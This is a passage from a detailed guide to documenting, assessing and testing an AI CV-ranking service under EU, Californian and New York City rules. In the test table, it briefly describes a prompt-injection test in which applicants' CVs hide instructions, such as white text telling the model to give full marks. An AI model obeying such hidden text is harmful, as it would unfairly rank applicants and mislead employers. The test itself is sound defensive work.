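The first remedy is to pin the version by requesting the dated snapshot in every call to the supplier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that suppliers typically offer pinned versions, and that regulators who make an initial assessment assume the model will stay the same. Suppliers may still change the software or hardware that runs the model, or alter the model itself to block a newly discovered way around its safeguards. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) is about this kind of drift,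 in which the supplier keeps the dated name and considers the model unchanged. Pinning protects the vendor from a planned switch to new weights, but it doesn't prove that nothing changed.

Outsiders can detect some hidden changes. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and some suppliers disclose these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used them to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. However, only 23 percent of the reachable access points on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore uses only the access an ordinary user has, without seeing the model's internals. It tests the assumption that the model's parameters are unchanged, while limiting false alarms, missed changes and the cost of the queries.

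The vendor also needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes. Schnurr finds that the AI Act contains little on how companies along the supply chain should notify each other. A useful clause would require, say, 90 days' notice before the supplier alters or retires a snapshot, and would cover changes to filters and hidden instructions as well as weights. It would also require the supplier to keep the old and new versions available at the same time so the vendor can compare them. If the supplier offers only its standard terms, the vendor should put those in the file. The employer needs a similar promise from the vendor.

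If the supplier offers no pinned version, the vendor has to re-test regularly. It could also send the same 50 invented CVs to the service every day and compare the scores with those from August. Scores can vary slightly between runs even when nothing has changed. If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points and the variations are independent, the average of 50 scores has a standard deviation of 2/√50, or about 0.28 points. Chance would then rarely produce a one-point shift from a well-measured baseline, so the vendor should run the full test battery if it sees one. An unchanged average is weaker evidence that the system is the same, because scores for nurses could rise while those for engineers fall by the same amount.

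### The AI bill of materials

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. Software companies keep similar lists of the components in each release, in a format that other software can read. If someone discovers a flaw in version 5.1 of the CV text extractor, the vendor can search these lists to find every release that contains that version.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes SPDX, which the Linux Foundation developed, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP, as widely used formats that have also become formal standards. Ordinary component lists were a poor fit for AI because they had little room for models and data. Both formats now have fields for these. A developer's draft, GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, matches some of the CycloneDX fields to the information that an AI list should contain. The main ones in the two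 formats are:

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of component | "machine-learning-model" | AI package |
| Name and version | name, version | name, packageVersion |
| Design and training | modelParameters, inside a model card | typeOfModel, hyperparameter, informationAboutTraining |
| Training data | Separate component of type "data" | Dataset package, linked to the model as "trainedOn" |
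| Intended use | useCases | informationAboutApplication |
| Known limits | technicalLimitations | limitation, safetyRiskAssessment |
| Fingerprint of a file | hashes | verifiedUsing |

Governments have started to agree on the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of elements in May, and TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* gives its seven groups: metadata about the SBOM itself, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. The guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

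A correctly formatted list can still contain very little. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined 97,940 lists generated for models that developers had published on Hugging Face. The lists were valid, and many had the basic identifying fields, but they often lacked information about limitations, safety risks and intended use. The paper recommends that tools distinguish useful documentation from fields that are merely filled in. A tool that counts completed fields would give "see website" the same credit as a careful description of the model's limits.

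For the CV-ranking service, the largest gap will probably be training data. The vendor can create a data component and mark its contents as undisclosed, but it can't list datasets that the supplier keeps secret. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX with a hash of the model file, which works well when a company runs the model itself. But a vendor that rents its model has no file to check, even if the supplier publishes a hash or signs the model.

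### What the model's supplier discloses, and what it refuses

The easiest document to obtain is the system card, which many model companies publish with a new model. It usually describes the tests the company ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. It may discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons at length but not mention CVs. It may also describe the company's own chatbot, with filters that the vendor's service lacks.

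The AI Act also entitles the vendor to the set of documents for product builders. Annex XII lists what they must cover:

- the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it suits and the acceptable-use policy
- the release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means for building the model into a product
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training data, and how the supplier selected and cleaned it.

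The Act protects trade secrets, so a supplier can describe its data in fairly general terms. The European Commission says that it has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but that suppliers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A vendor that builds on an older model may therefore have little to put in its file for now.

The employer has no right to the supplier's Annex XII documents. It can read the public system card and ask the vendor for the rest. If the supplier gave the vendor the documents in confidence, the vendor may only be able to show them to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement.

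The vendor should record its unanswered questions as carefully as the answers. For release 2.4, the entries could read:

| Question on 3 July 2026 | Reply | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| How did the model score men and women in hiring tests? | Refused on 14 July; results confidential | Ran its own test with pairs of CVs |
| Did the training data include CVs? | Partial answer on 14 July: "public and licensed sources" | Recorded this as unknown and wrote new CVs for its tests |
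| Will the supplier announce changes to its serving software? | No reply by 31 August | Started a daily check of 50 CVs |

With the dates and replies, an auditor can see whether the vendor asked before release and whether its own tests made up for the missing information. "Not available" alone would not show whether the supplier refused to share its results or never ran the test. The vendor should ask again when it renews the contract or moves to a new model.

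### When a change makes a new system in law

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current customer. A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the modified system counts as a new AI system.

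Schnurr discusses a case much like the CV-ranking service. A retailer uses a system that a vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds analysis of applicants' videos. These changes are probably substantial. It is less clear whether they would be if the retailer only extended the system to all its vacancies, retrained it on the last 12 months of applications or lowered the cut-off score. The same uncertainty applies if the vendor switches to a newer language model that significantly changes the system's accuracy.

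A vendor that initially assessed its ranker for all kinds of jobs, with cut-offs between 20 and 60, would have more to test at the start but could allow more changes later than a vendor with a narrower assessment. If an employer substantially modifies the system, the employer becomes its provider and takes over the duty to assess it.

The definition covers a change that affects compliance, while Recital 128 covers one that "may" affect it, such as a new operating system. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, follows the broader wording. If the vendor switches to a newer language model and the service passes every test again, the vendor could argue from the definition that compliance was never affected. AESIA might still require a new assessment because the switch could have affected it.

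The EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr uses to interpret the Act, does not require companies to repeat tests for a new assessment on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. After switching models, the vendor would have to repeat its accuracy and bias tests, but it could keep its description of the recruiters' screen.

Small updates can add up to a large change even if none is substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of their combined effect, but would otherwise exempt routine updates from the rule so that companies don't avoid improving their systems. That concern is reasonable, though the exemption also suits the companies that supported or contributed to the project, including Apple and Microsoft. *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

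A vendor that retrains the rented model with its own data could also become the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's test is whether the retraining used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* expects few companies to reach this threshold at present. Those that reach it have to document only their modification.

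### Planning changes in advance

A vendor can avoid some reassessments by describing future changes in its initial assessment. Annex IV, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a detailed description of these changes, the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, and signed test reports covering the changes. The explicit exemption in Article 43 covers only systems that continue to learn in use. The CV-ranking service does not learn from its users, so its vendor would have to rely on the general definition.

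The US Food and Drug Administration already uses a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell an AI device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA's 2024 guidance divides the plan into three parts, which the CV-ranking vendor could adapt:

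| Part of the FDA plan | Possible entry for the CV-ranking service |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Move to a later snapshot of the same language model; no change to the purpose or the human review |
| Modification protocol | Score 500 test CVs with both snapshots; switch only if accuracy does not fall and the average gap between paired CVs of men and women stays below 1 point; tell employers 30 days before |
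| Impact assessment | A new snapshot could treat career breaks differently; the paired CVs include such breaks |

The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. The CV-ranking vendor would approve its own plan under the Act's self-assessment procedure. An authority could decide years later that "a later snapshot" was too vague to count as planned, so precise limits would help the vendor's case. The plan should also cover what happens if the new snapshot fails after the supplier has announced the old one's retirement, since the vendor may then have to suspend the service.

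Even a carefully planned change to one AI system can cause problems in another. In a hospital example from Schnurr, one system estimates patients' surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold on the ward. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. If both systems' identity records list the connection, the provider of the risk system knows whom to warn before the update.

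## Risk and impact assessments

A risk assessment judges what could go wrong with an AI system, while an impact assessment describes how the system affects people, groups and society, even if the organisation loses nothing. For example, a good applicant might miss out on an interview because of a biased CV ranker even if the vendor loses no customers, so a list of the vendor's business risks could leave out that harm.

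### Four documents that companies confuse

A company that sells or uses AI in Europe may come across four assessments with similar names and overlapping contents.

| Document | Who writes it | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management record (AI Act, Article 9) | Provider of a high-risk system | Before sale, then throughout the system's life | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; measures; tests; remaining risk |
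| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Certain deployers | Before first use, with updates when the facts change | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; people affected; likely harms; human oversight; plans for when harm occurs |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | The controller, which decides why and how to process personal data | Before the processing starts | The processing and its purpose; whether it is necessary and proportionate; risks to people; safeguards |
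| AI system impact assessment (ISO/IEC 42001) | Any organisation that follows the standard | When the organisation's own procedure requires it | Effects on individuals, groups and societies |

When release 2.4 went into use on 1 September 2026, only the data protection assessment was compulsory. The AI Act's two assessments apply from December 2027, and ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary.

Article 9 requires the vendor to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and to add what it learns after the sale. It covers only risks that the vendor can reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. The vendor must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act sets no threshold for "acceptable". The July amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 9 unchanged.

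The employer writes the data protection assessment because it decided to rank applicants by software. The GDPR requires one when an organisation uses automated systems to evaluate people systematically and extensively and bases significant decisions on the results. Having a recruiter confirm each rejection doesn't remove this duty. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, takes 64 pages to cover such an assessment, including the legal basis, data minimisation, storage limits, risks to people and the opinions of the people concerned. *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (Liebermann, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board has also drafted a standard form.

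According to the law firm Freshfields, a data protection assessment concentrates on risks connected with personal data, while a fundamental rights assessment also covers matters such as freedom of expression and access to justice. The two overlap more than this suggests, because Article 35 concerns risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in general. If the ranker discriminates by age, that belongs in the employer's data protection assessment too.

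ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment in clause 6.1.4, and ISMS.online's *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5* describes the related group of controls. Thamer James' *ISO 42001 impacts of AI systems* (2025) includes people's "life opportunities" among the effects to consider, and these clearly include hiring. Gierl's *ISO 42001* (2026) explains that the contents of the assessment depend on the organisation's role. The vendor would examine the harm its service could cause as a product, and the employer would examine how its own use of the service affects applicants.

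A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to carry out the assessment. The law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* describes the standard's template, list of possible harms and benefits, and advice on who should approve the result. The standard is guidance, although CMS calls some of its advice "requirements". An auditor can therefore find the employer in breach of clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, but not of ISO/IEC 42005.

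### Who must assess fundamental rights

The example employer does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires one from public bodies and private providers of public services for every high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It requires one from other deployers only if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

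The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. The example employer provides none of these. A private hospital would probably have the duty under Article 27 if it used the same service to recruit nurses, because the duty depends on the kind of organisation the deployer is as well as on what the system does.

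Advisers sometimes misstate who must carry out the assessment. In its *FRIA Guide*, Secure Privacy, which sells privacy software, gives the example of a business that ranks job applicants from their CVs and says the assessment becomes a legal obligation for that business on 2 August 2026. The date was correct until the European Union postponed it, but Article 27 never placed a general duty on deployers "in employment".

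The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents a draft of the form that deployers will have to use to report their results. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Since July 2026, deployers may refer to the relevant parts of their data protection assessment, or copy them in, instead of rewriting them.

### California's rules

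California has required risk assessments for some uses of personal data since 1 January 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, and job applicants count as consumers. Using "automated decisionmaking technology" for a significant decision such as hiring is one of the uses that requires an assessment.

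A tool falls under that term only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It falls outside the definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who confirms a rejection within seconds can hardly have analysed anything, so whether this trigger applies could depend on the employer's own logs.

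The employer might need an assessment anyway, because processing sensitive personal information is a separate trigger. Even after filtering, a CV may mention a disability or a post in a trade union.

The assessment must weigh the risks to consumers' privacy against the benefits. The business has to record:

- a specific purpose ("to improve our services" is too vague)
- the personal information it will use, and the minimum it needs
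- the logic and limits of the automated tool, and how it will use the output
- the benefits, the negative effects and the causes of those effects
- the planned safeguards
- whether it will go ahead
- who supplied the information, and who reviewed or approved the assessment, and when.

Discrimination and lost economic opportunities count as negative effects, so the rules cover more than privacy. At least one approver must have the authority to take part in deciding whether to go ahead. The employer can reuse an assessment it wrote under another law, such as the GDPR, if it adds anything California requires that the original lacks.

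The business must finish the assessment before the processing starts. For processing that began before 2026, the deadline is 31 December 2027 (Alston & Bird, 2026). The business must then review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a change that creates or increases a harm or weakens a safeguard. It must keep every version for five years after completion or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer.

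For assessments from 2026 and 2027, the business must tell the agency by 1 April 2028 how many it carried out, for which activities and with which categories of personal information. It doesn't routinely file the assessments themselves. A member of its executive management who is directly responsible for the assessments must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried them out and that the filed information is true. The certification doesn't cover whether the judgements in the assessments were sound. To check those judgements, the agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business must send within 30 days.

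A vendor of automated decision-making technology must also give its business customers all the available facts they need for their own assessments, but only if the technology was trained on personal information. A language model trained on large amounts of public text would almost certainly meet that condition, though the CV-ranking vendor can pass on only what the model's supplier has told it.

### One risk from start to finish

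A risk register is a table with one row for each risk. The vendor of the CV-ranking service could record the risk of age bias as follows, again with invented details:

| Field | Entry for release 2.4 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | R-07: the service ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones |
| Cause | The filter leaves graduation years and job dates in the CV, and the language model can infer age from them |
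| People affected | Applicants over 50, about 6,000 of the employer's 40,000 a year |
| Likelihood and severity before controls | Likely, because a trial with prompt version 16 showed a gap; serious, because an applicant can lose a job and never learn why |
| Controls | Prompt version 17 instructs the model to disregard graduation years and experience beyond what the job requires; a recruiter opens every application |
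| Rejected option | Removing all dates, because some jobs require recent experience |
| Linked test | T-14, pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation year and early career, run on 18 August 2026 |
| Residual risk | Possible and serious; the average gap was 0.6 points, against a limit of 1 point |
| Accepted by | Ines Moreau, the vendor's managing director, 27 August 2026 |
| Next review | 1 March 2027; earlier if the model or prompt changes or an applicant complains about age |

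The row begins with a developer's observation that a CV without a date of birth can still contain a degree from 1989. The cause determines which controls could work. For example, removing more names will not help if the model infers age from dates.

The vendor rates likelihood as rare, possible, likely or almost certain, and severity as minor, moderate, serious or critical. The new prompt makes the harm less likely, so the likelihood rating falls. The severity rating stays the same because an applicant who loses a job through age bias is harmed as much as before.

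The test result helps show how large the residual risk is. Suppose a vacancy attracts 200 applicants whose scores are spread evenly over 40 points, or five applicants per point. A gap of 0.6 points then moves an older applicant down about three places. That may not matter much if recruiters do read every application, but it could matter if they lose concentration towards the end of the list. The gap is also an average, so it may be larger for some jobs.

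The recruiters work for the employer, so the vendor can't make sure they open every application. The employer needs its own row for the same hazard, with its own owner and evidence. If it relies on the vendor's row alone, nobody at the employer is responsible for half the controls.

Ms Moreau has accepted a risk that falls on applicants over 50, who had no say in her decision and will probably never hear of it. Under the GDPR, controllers must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". California requires businesses to involve the employees who take part in the processing, but consulting consumers or outside experts on bias is optional. The employer could ask a few older job seekers to comment on the row before launch, which would cost little.

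### What auditors look for

An auditor can follow the row in both directions. Starting from R-07, the auditor looks up test T-14 and checks that it covered release 2.4 with prompt version 17. Starting from the prompt, the auditor asks why it contains an instruction about graduation years and should arrive back at R-07. If the report on T-14 described prompt version 16 instead, the vendor would have no evidence for the lower rating.

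The auditor should also check the dates. Ms Moreau accepted the risk on 27 August, five days before launch. Anyone can backdate a document, so the auditor should compare that date with the file's edit history or the email that asked for her approval. An assessment written after launch can still be accurate, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to launch.

Companies should also assess later changes in advance. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, advises reassessment before changes such as new users, new data or a different legal context. California's 45-day limit is more lenient because it runs from the date of the change, so an employer that follows the ISO guidance should meet it easily.

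Rejected options are good evidence that an assessment influenced a decision. The vendor considered removing all dates and wrote down why it did not, so a critic can dispute the reason, for example by arguing that the vendor could have removed graduation years and kept the dates of recent jobs. By contrast, if a register lists 60 risks and the first control proposed for each one was enough, someone may have written the register to justify a finished product.

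The register should also change after an incident. One of R-07's two controls depends on recruiters opening every application, so the two unconfirmed rejections in the first section's example weaken that control. If a bulk command caused both rejections, the employer could disable it and tell the vendor, who would reopen R-07 and reconsider the rating. A row unchanged since August would suggest that nobody uses the register.

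Gierl, who works for the audit firm Schellman, reports that auditors ask for three kinds of evidence of human oversight: logs, records of cases staff escalated, and proof that staff learned how to review and override the system's output. Gierl also says providers often can't produce a documented bias analysis. Certification auditors usually read only a sample of a company's assessments, so they may miss a weak one.

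### Are the scores guesses?

The main criticism of risk registers is that their scores are guesses that look like measurements. Many companies number the levels and multiply likelihood by severity. On four-level scales, R-07's score would fall from 3 × 3 = 9 to 2 × 3 = 6. Nobody has measured a one-third reduction in risk, although the change in score suggests one.

The numbers only rank the levels, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. If "possible" covers everything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, two risks with the same score can differ tenfold in likelihood. A nuisance that is almost certain (4 × 1) gets the same score as a rare catastrophe (1 × 4). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a matrix of this kind can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When more frequent harms tend to be milder, as they often are, its ratings can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

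Defenders of scoring reply that it was always meant to make people give reasons and to make someone responsible, not to measure anything. Once the vendor has written "likely", a colleague can ask why it isn't "possible", and the answer goes into the register under somebody's name. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies with general-purpose models must assign four separate responsibilities: oversight of risks, ownership of them, support and monitoring, and assurance. A small vendor can't staff four departments, but it can make sure that someone besides the person who accepts R-07 has also checked it.

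This reply is a good argument for writing assessments but a weaker one for scoring them. California requires causes, safeguards, a decision and named approvers, but does not require scores. Scores do help a vendor with 60 risks decide which to deal with first, and even rough levels are better than working through the register in the order people thought of the risks.

A company can rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each fundamental right, without using numeric scores or averaging across rights. Averaging can hide a serious problem. If a system has a critical effect on non-discrimination (4) and minor effects on three other rights (1 each), the average is 1.75, which looks harmless. Rijo (2026) describes the four-level method in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. The method comes from Mantelero (2026), *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment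 (FRIA) and AI*, a note for EU-funded researchers that is expressly not official guidance. The Catalan data protection authority offers deployers a free tool that also rates each affected right separately (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

A rating of "likely" is harder to multiply than a "3", but it can be just as much of a guess. The critics are right to object to multiplying risk scores, and their criticism applies fully to a register that gives scores without reasons. R-07's likelihood rating is better supported because it rests partly on a test that someone else can repeat. Its severity rating is still a judgement about what losing a job means to an applicant, which no software test can settle. An auditor who doubts the ratings can ask two people to rate the same ten risks separately and compare the results, or ask whether a high rating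 has ever delayed a release.

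## Test records and how long they stay valid

A test record describes how one version of an AI system performed on a set of tests on a particular date. The European Commission's text of Annex IV requires a high-risk system's documentation to include "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must also describe the test data and explain how it measured accuracy, robustness and potential discrimination. Without these details, nobody could check the result in a signed and dated report that said only "bias test passed".

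### What one record contains

For T-14, the risk register's test of age bias with paired CVs, the record could look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry for T-14 |
|---|---|
| System | Release 2.4: Corvid 3 snapshot of 15 June 2026, prompt version 17, filters version 6, text extractor version 5.1 |
| Date | 18 August 2026 |
| Test set | "Age pairs", version 3; 400 unpublished pairs, with a fingerprint of the file |
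| Settings | Temperature 0; same servers as in live use |
| Trials | Three per CV, 2,400 scores in total |
| Metric | Average score of the younger versions minus that of the older versions |
| Pass threshold | Upper end of the 95 percent interval below 1 point; fixed on 3 August |
| Result | 0.6 points; 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Failures | 27 pairs with a gap above 5 points, 11 of them for warehouse jobs; all listed |
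| Earlier runs | 6 August, prompt version 16, test set version 2: 1.9 points, failed |
| Tester | Vendor's test engineer, who did not write the prompt; signed 19 August |

The vendor fixed the pass threshold before the first run. If it had waited for the results, it could have picked one that release 2.4 was certain to meet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which government AI institutes wrote together, also advises evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. If they refine the test, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

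The record should include earlier runs because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a test wrongly passes a biased release 5 percent of the time. A vendor that tests ten versions of the prompt, all equally biased, has about a 40 percent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95^10). An auditor who sees only the passing report would have no reason to doubt it.

The second run also used new pairs of CVs, because the vendor's developers had studied the failed pairs while rewriting the prompt. A pass on the same pairs might have shown only that the new prompt suited those CVs.

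### The tests for release 2.4

The vendor runs the same test battery on every release. The employer carries out the last test because it involves its own recruiters.

| Test | What the testers did | Pass threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Had two experienced recruiters judge 600 invented CVs, then checked how often the service ranked a suitable applicant above an unsuitable one | At least 85% | 89% |
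| Bias | Compared paired CVs that differ only in signs of age, sex or ethnic origin | Upper end of each interval below 1 point | Age 0.9, sex 0.5, ethnic origin 0.8 |
| Robustness | Changed the layout, spelling or wording of 200 CVs but not the facts | At least 90% of scores move by 5 points or less | 194 of 200 |
| Prompt injection | Hid instructions in 300 CVs, such as white text telling the model to give full marks | No successful attack | 0 of 300 |
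| Privacy leakage | Checked whether the filter removed the name, photograph and date of birth from 1,000 CVs | At most 1% missed | 2 missed |
| Human review | Gave 20 recruiters five applications each with deliberately wrong scores | Recruiters correct at least 75% | 86 of 100 |

The right measure of accuracy depends on what the employer wants. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives hiring as an example. One business may care most about not missing strong candidates, another about filtering out unqualified ones. Release 2.4 has no cut-off score, so the vendor tested how well it ranks applicants. If the vendor had used a language model instead of recruiters to judge the CVs, it should have compared a representative sample of the model's judgments with human ones.

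A test that passes can still reveal a problem. The filter missed a date of birth in two CVs, both with two columns. If a fifth of real applicants use that layout but only a few of the test CVs did, the filter will miss far more than 0.2 percent of birth dates in real CVs. The human review result is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only 20 people, who knew about the test and may be less careful in their ordinary work.

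A single test run can also be misleading. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same AI agent often produced different outcomes when the researchers repeated a task under identical conditions, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. The researchers therefore run each task five times and vary the wording. A developer can fix failures that always occur on the same tasks, or warn users about them, but nobody can plan around failures that move from task to task. A service that returns one score probably varies less than an agent, which takes many steps.

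### How many trials are enough

Release 2.4 resisted all 300 prompt injections, but its true failure rate may not be zero. The rule of three is a general shortcut for the calculation used on the 60 sampled rejections. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence. That limit is about 1 percent for 300 trials and 0.1 percent for 3,000.

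Suppose 800 of the employer's 40,000 applicants a year hide instructions in their CVs. At a failure rate of 1 percent, about eight of them would get an undeserved score, compared with about one at 0.1 percent. If one attack in the 300 trials had succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 1.6 percent.

Sending the same 300 CVs ten times each doesn't give the vendor 3,000 independent trials. The repeats show how consistently the service handles those CVs, but they don't test tricks that the vendor didn't include. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, makes a similar distinction between "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider range of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a larger margin of error, so two models can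 differ significantly on the test even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference on similar questions.

The margin of error in T-14 depends mainly on the number of pairs. The gaps between the paired CVs had a standard deviation of 3 points, so the standard error of the average was 3/√400, or 0.15 points. Doubling this gives the margin of about 0.3 points on either side of 0.6. With only 100 pairs and the same average gap, the interval would have run from 0 to 1.2, and release 2.4 would have failed.

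### NIST's guidance on testing

NIST's main guidance on automated tests of language models, AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it in January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The guidance is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI. The comment period ended on 31 March, and NIST's list of updates in early December showed no final version.

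In the draft, evaluators first define their objective and choose suitable benchmarks, then design, run and debug the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. The draft advises them to consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals, so a reader could see that 11 of the worst gaps in T-14 concerned warehouse jobs. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) also mentions confidence intervals and a warning against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. By that standard, the vendor may report that release 2.4 passed an age test on 400 pairs, but not that it is "free of age bias".

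Automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with verifiable answers. They work less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people, according to Smith. They therefore suit the vendor's robustness test but not the test of its recruiters. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, suits the whole service better because it sets out a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own aims. The most recent draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November. It deals with super intelligence ("SI") and uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI, so it matters little for a CV ranker.

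AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance, so an auditor can hold a vendor to it only if the vendor has promised to follow it.

### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest rule on how recent a test must be, although few employers have published audits under it. Its *§ 20-871 Requirements for automated employment decision tools* prohibits screening applicants with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law applies to jobs done at least part-time at an office in the city and to remote jobs attached to an office there.

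Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The department's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry* gives the example of CV-screening software that counts for more than human reviewers' scores. The example employer could argue that its score only sets the reading order and that recruiters decide for themselves. Whether that is true would again depend on how they use the ranking.

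New York City requires audits of automated employment decision tools to be independent. Nobody who helped develop, distribute or use the tool may audit it, and the auditor may not work for the vendor or employer or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that a vendor may commission the audit, but the employer remains responsible for making sure one took place.

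**What the auditor calculates.** For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out the share selected in each group and divides it by the share in the most successful group. The result is the impact ratio. Suppose the figures are:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4,000 | 1,200 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 3,000 | 720 | 24% | 24/30 = 0.80 |

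American regulators have long treated a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign of discrimination. The ratio here is exactly at that threshold, and would have fallen below it if the employer had selected one fewer woman. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.87, so whether the measured ratio is 0.80 or 0.79 is largely a matter of chance. However, random variation would almost never produce a six-point gap between the groups among 7,000 applicants. The ratio doesn't explain why the rates differ.

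The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. Age isn't one of the required categories, so an audit under Local Law 144 would not cover the risk that T-14 tests.

For a tool that gives scores, like the example service, the auditor instead finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This comparison can miss a serious bias at the top of the list. If 200 people apply and the employer interviews ten, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median even though all ten interviews go to men.

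The auditor normally has to use data from real applications. Invented CVs are allowed only if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and the city hasn't defined "statistically significant". In the rule's own example of a scoring tool, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.33. If two more had, the ratio would have been about 0.56. The auditor isn't allowed to guess applicants' sex or ethnic group from their names, so the employer has to ask for this information or use one of the exceptions.

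Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the audit and a summary on its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and impact ratios for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it started using the tool and keep everything online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

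Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 may keep using it under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* also does not require a new audit when the tool changes. If an auditor examined release 2.3 in August 2026, the employer could argue in September that the audit also covered release 2.4, despite its new prompt and newer language model.

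### Why results go out of date

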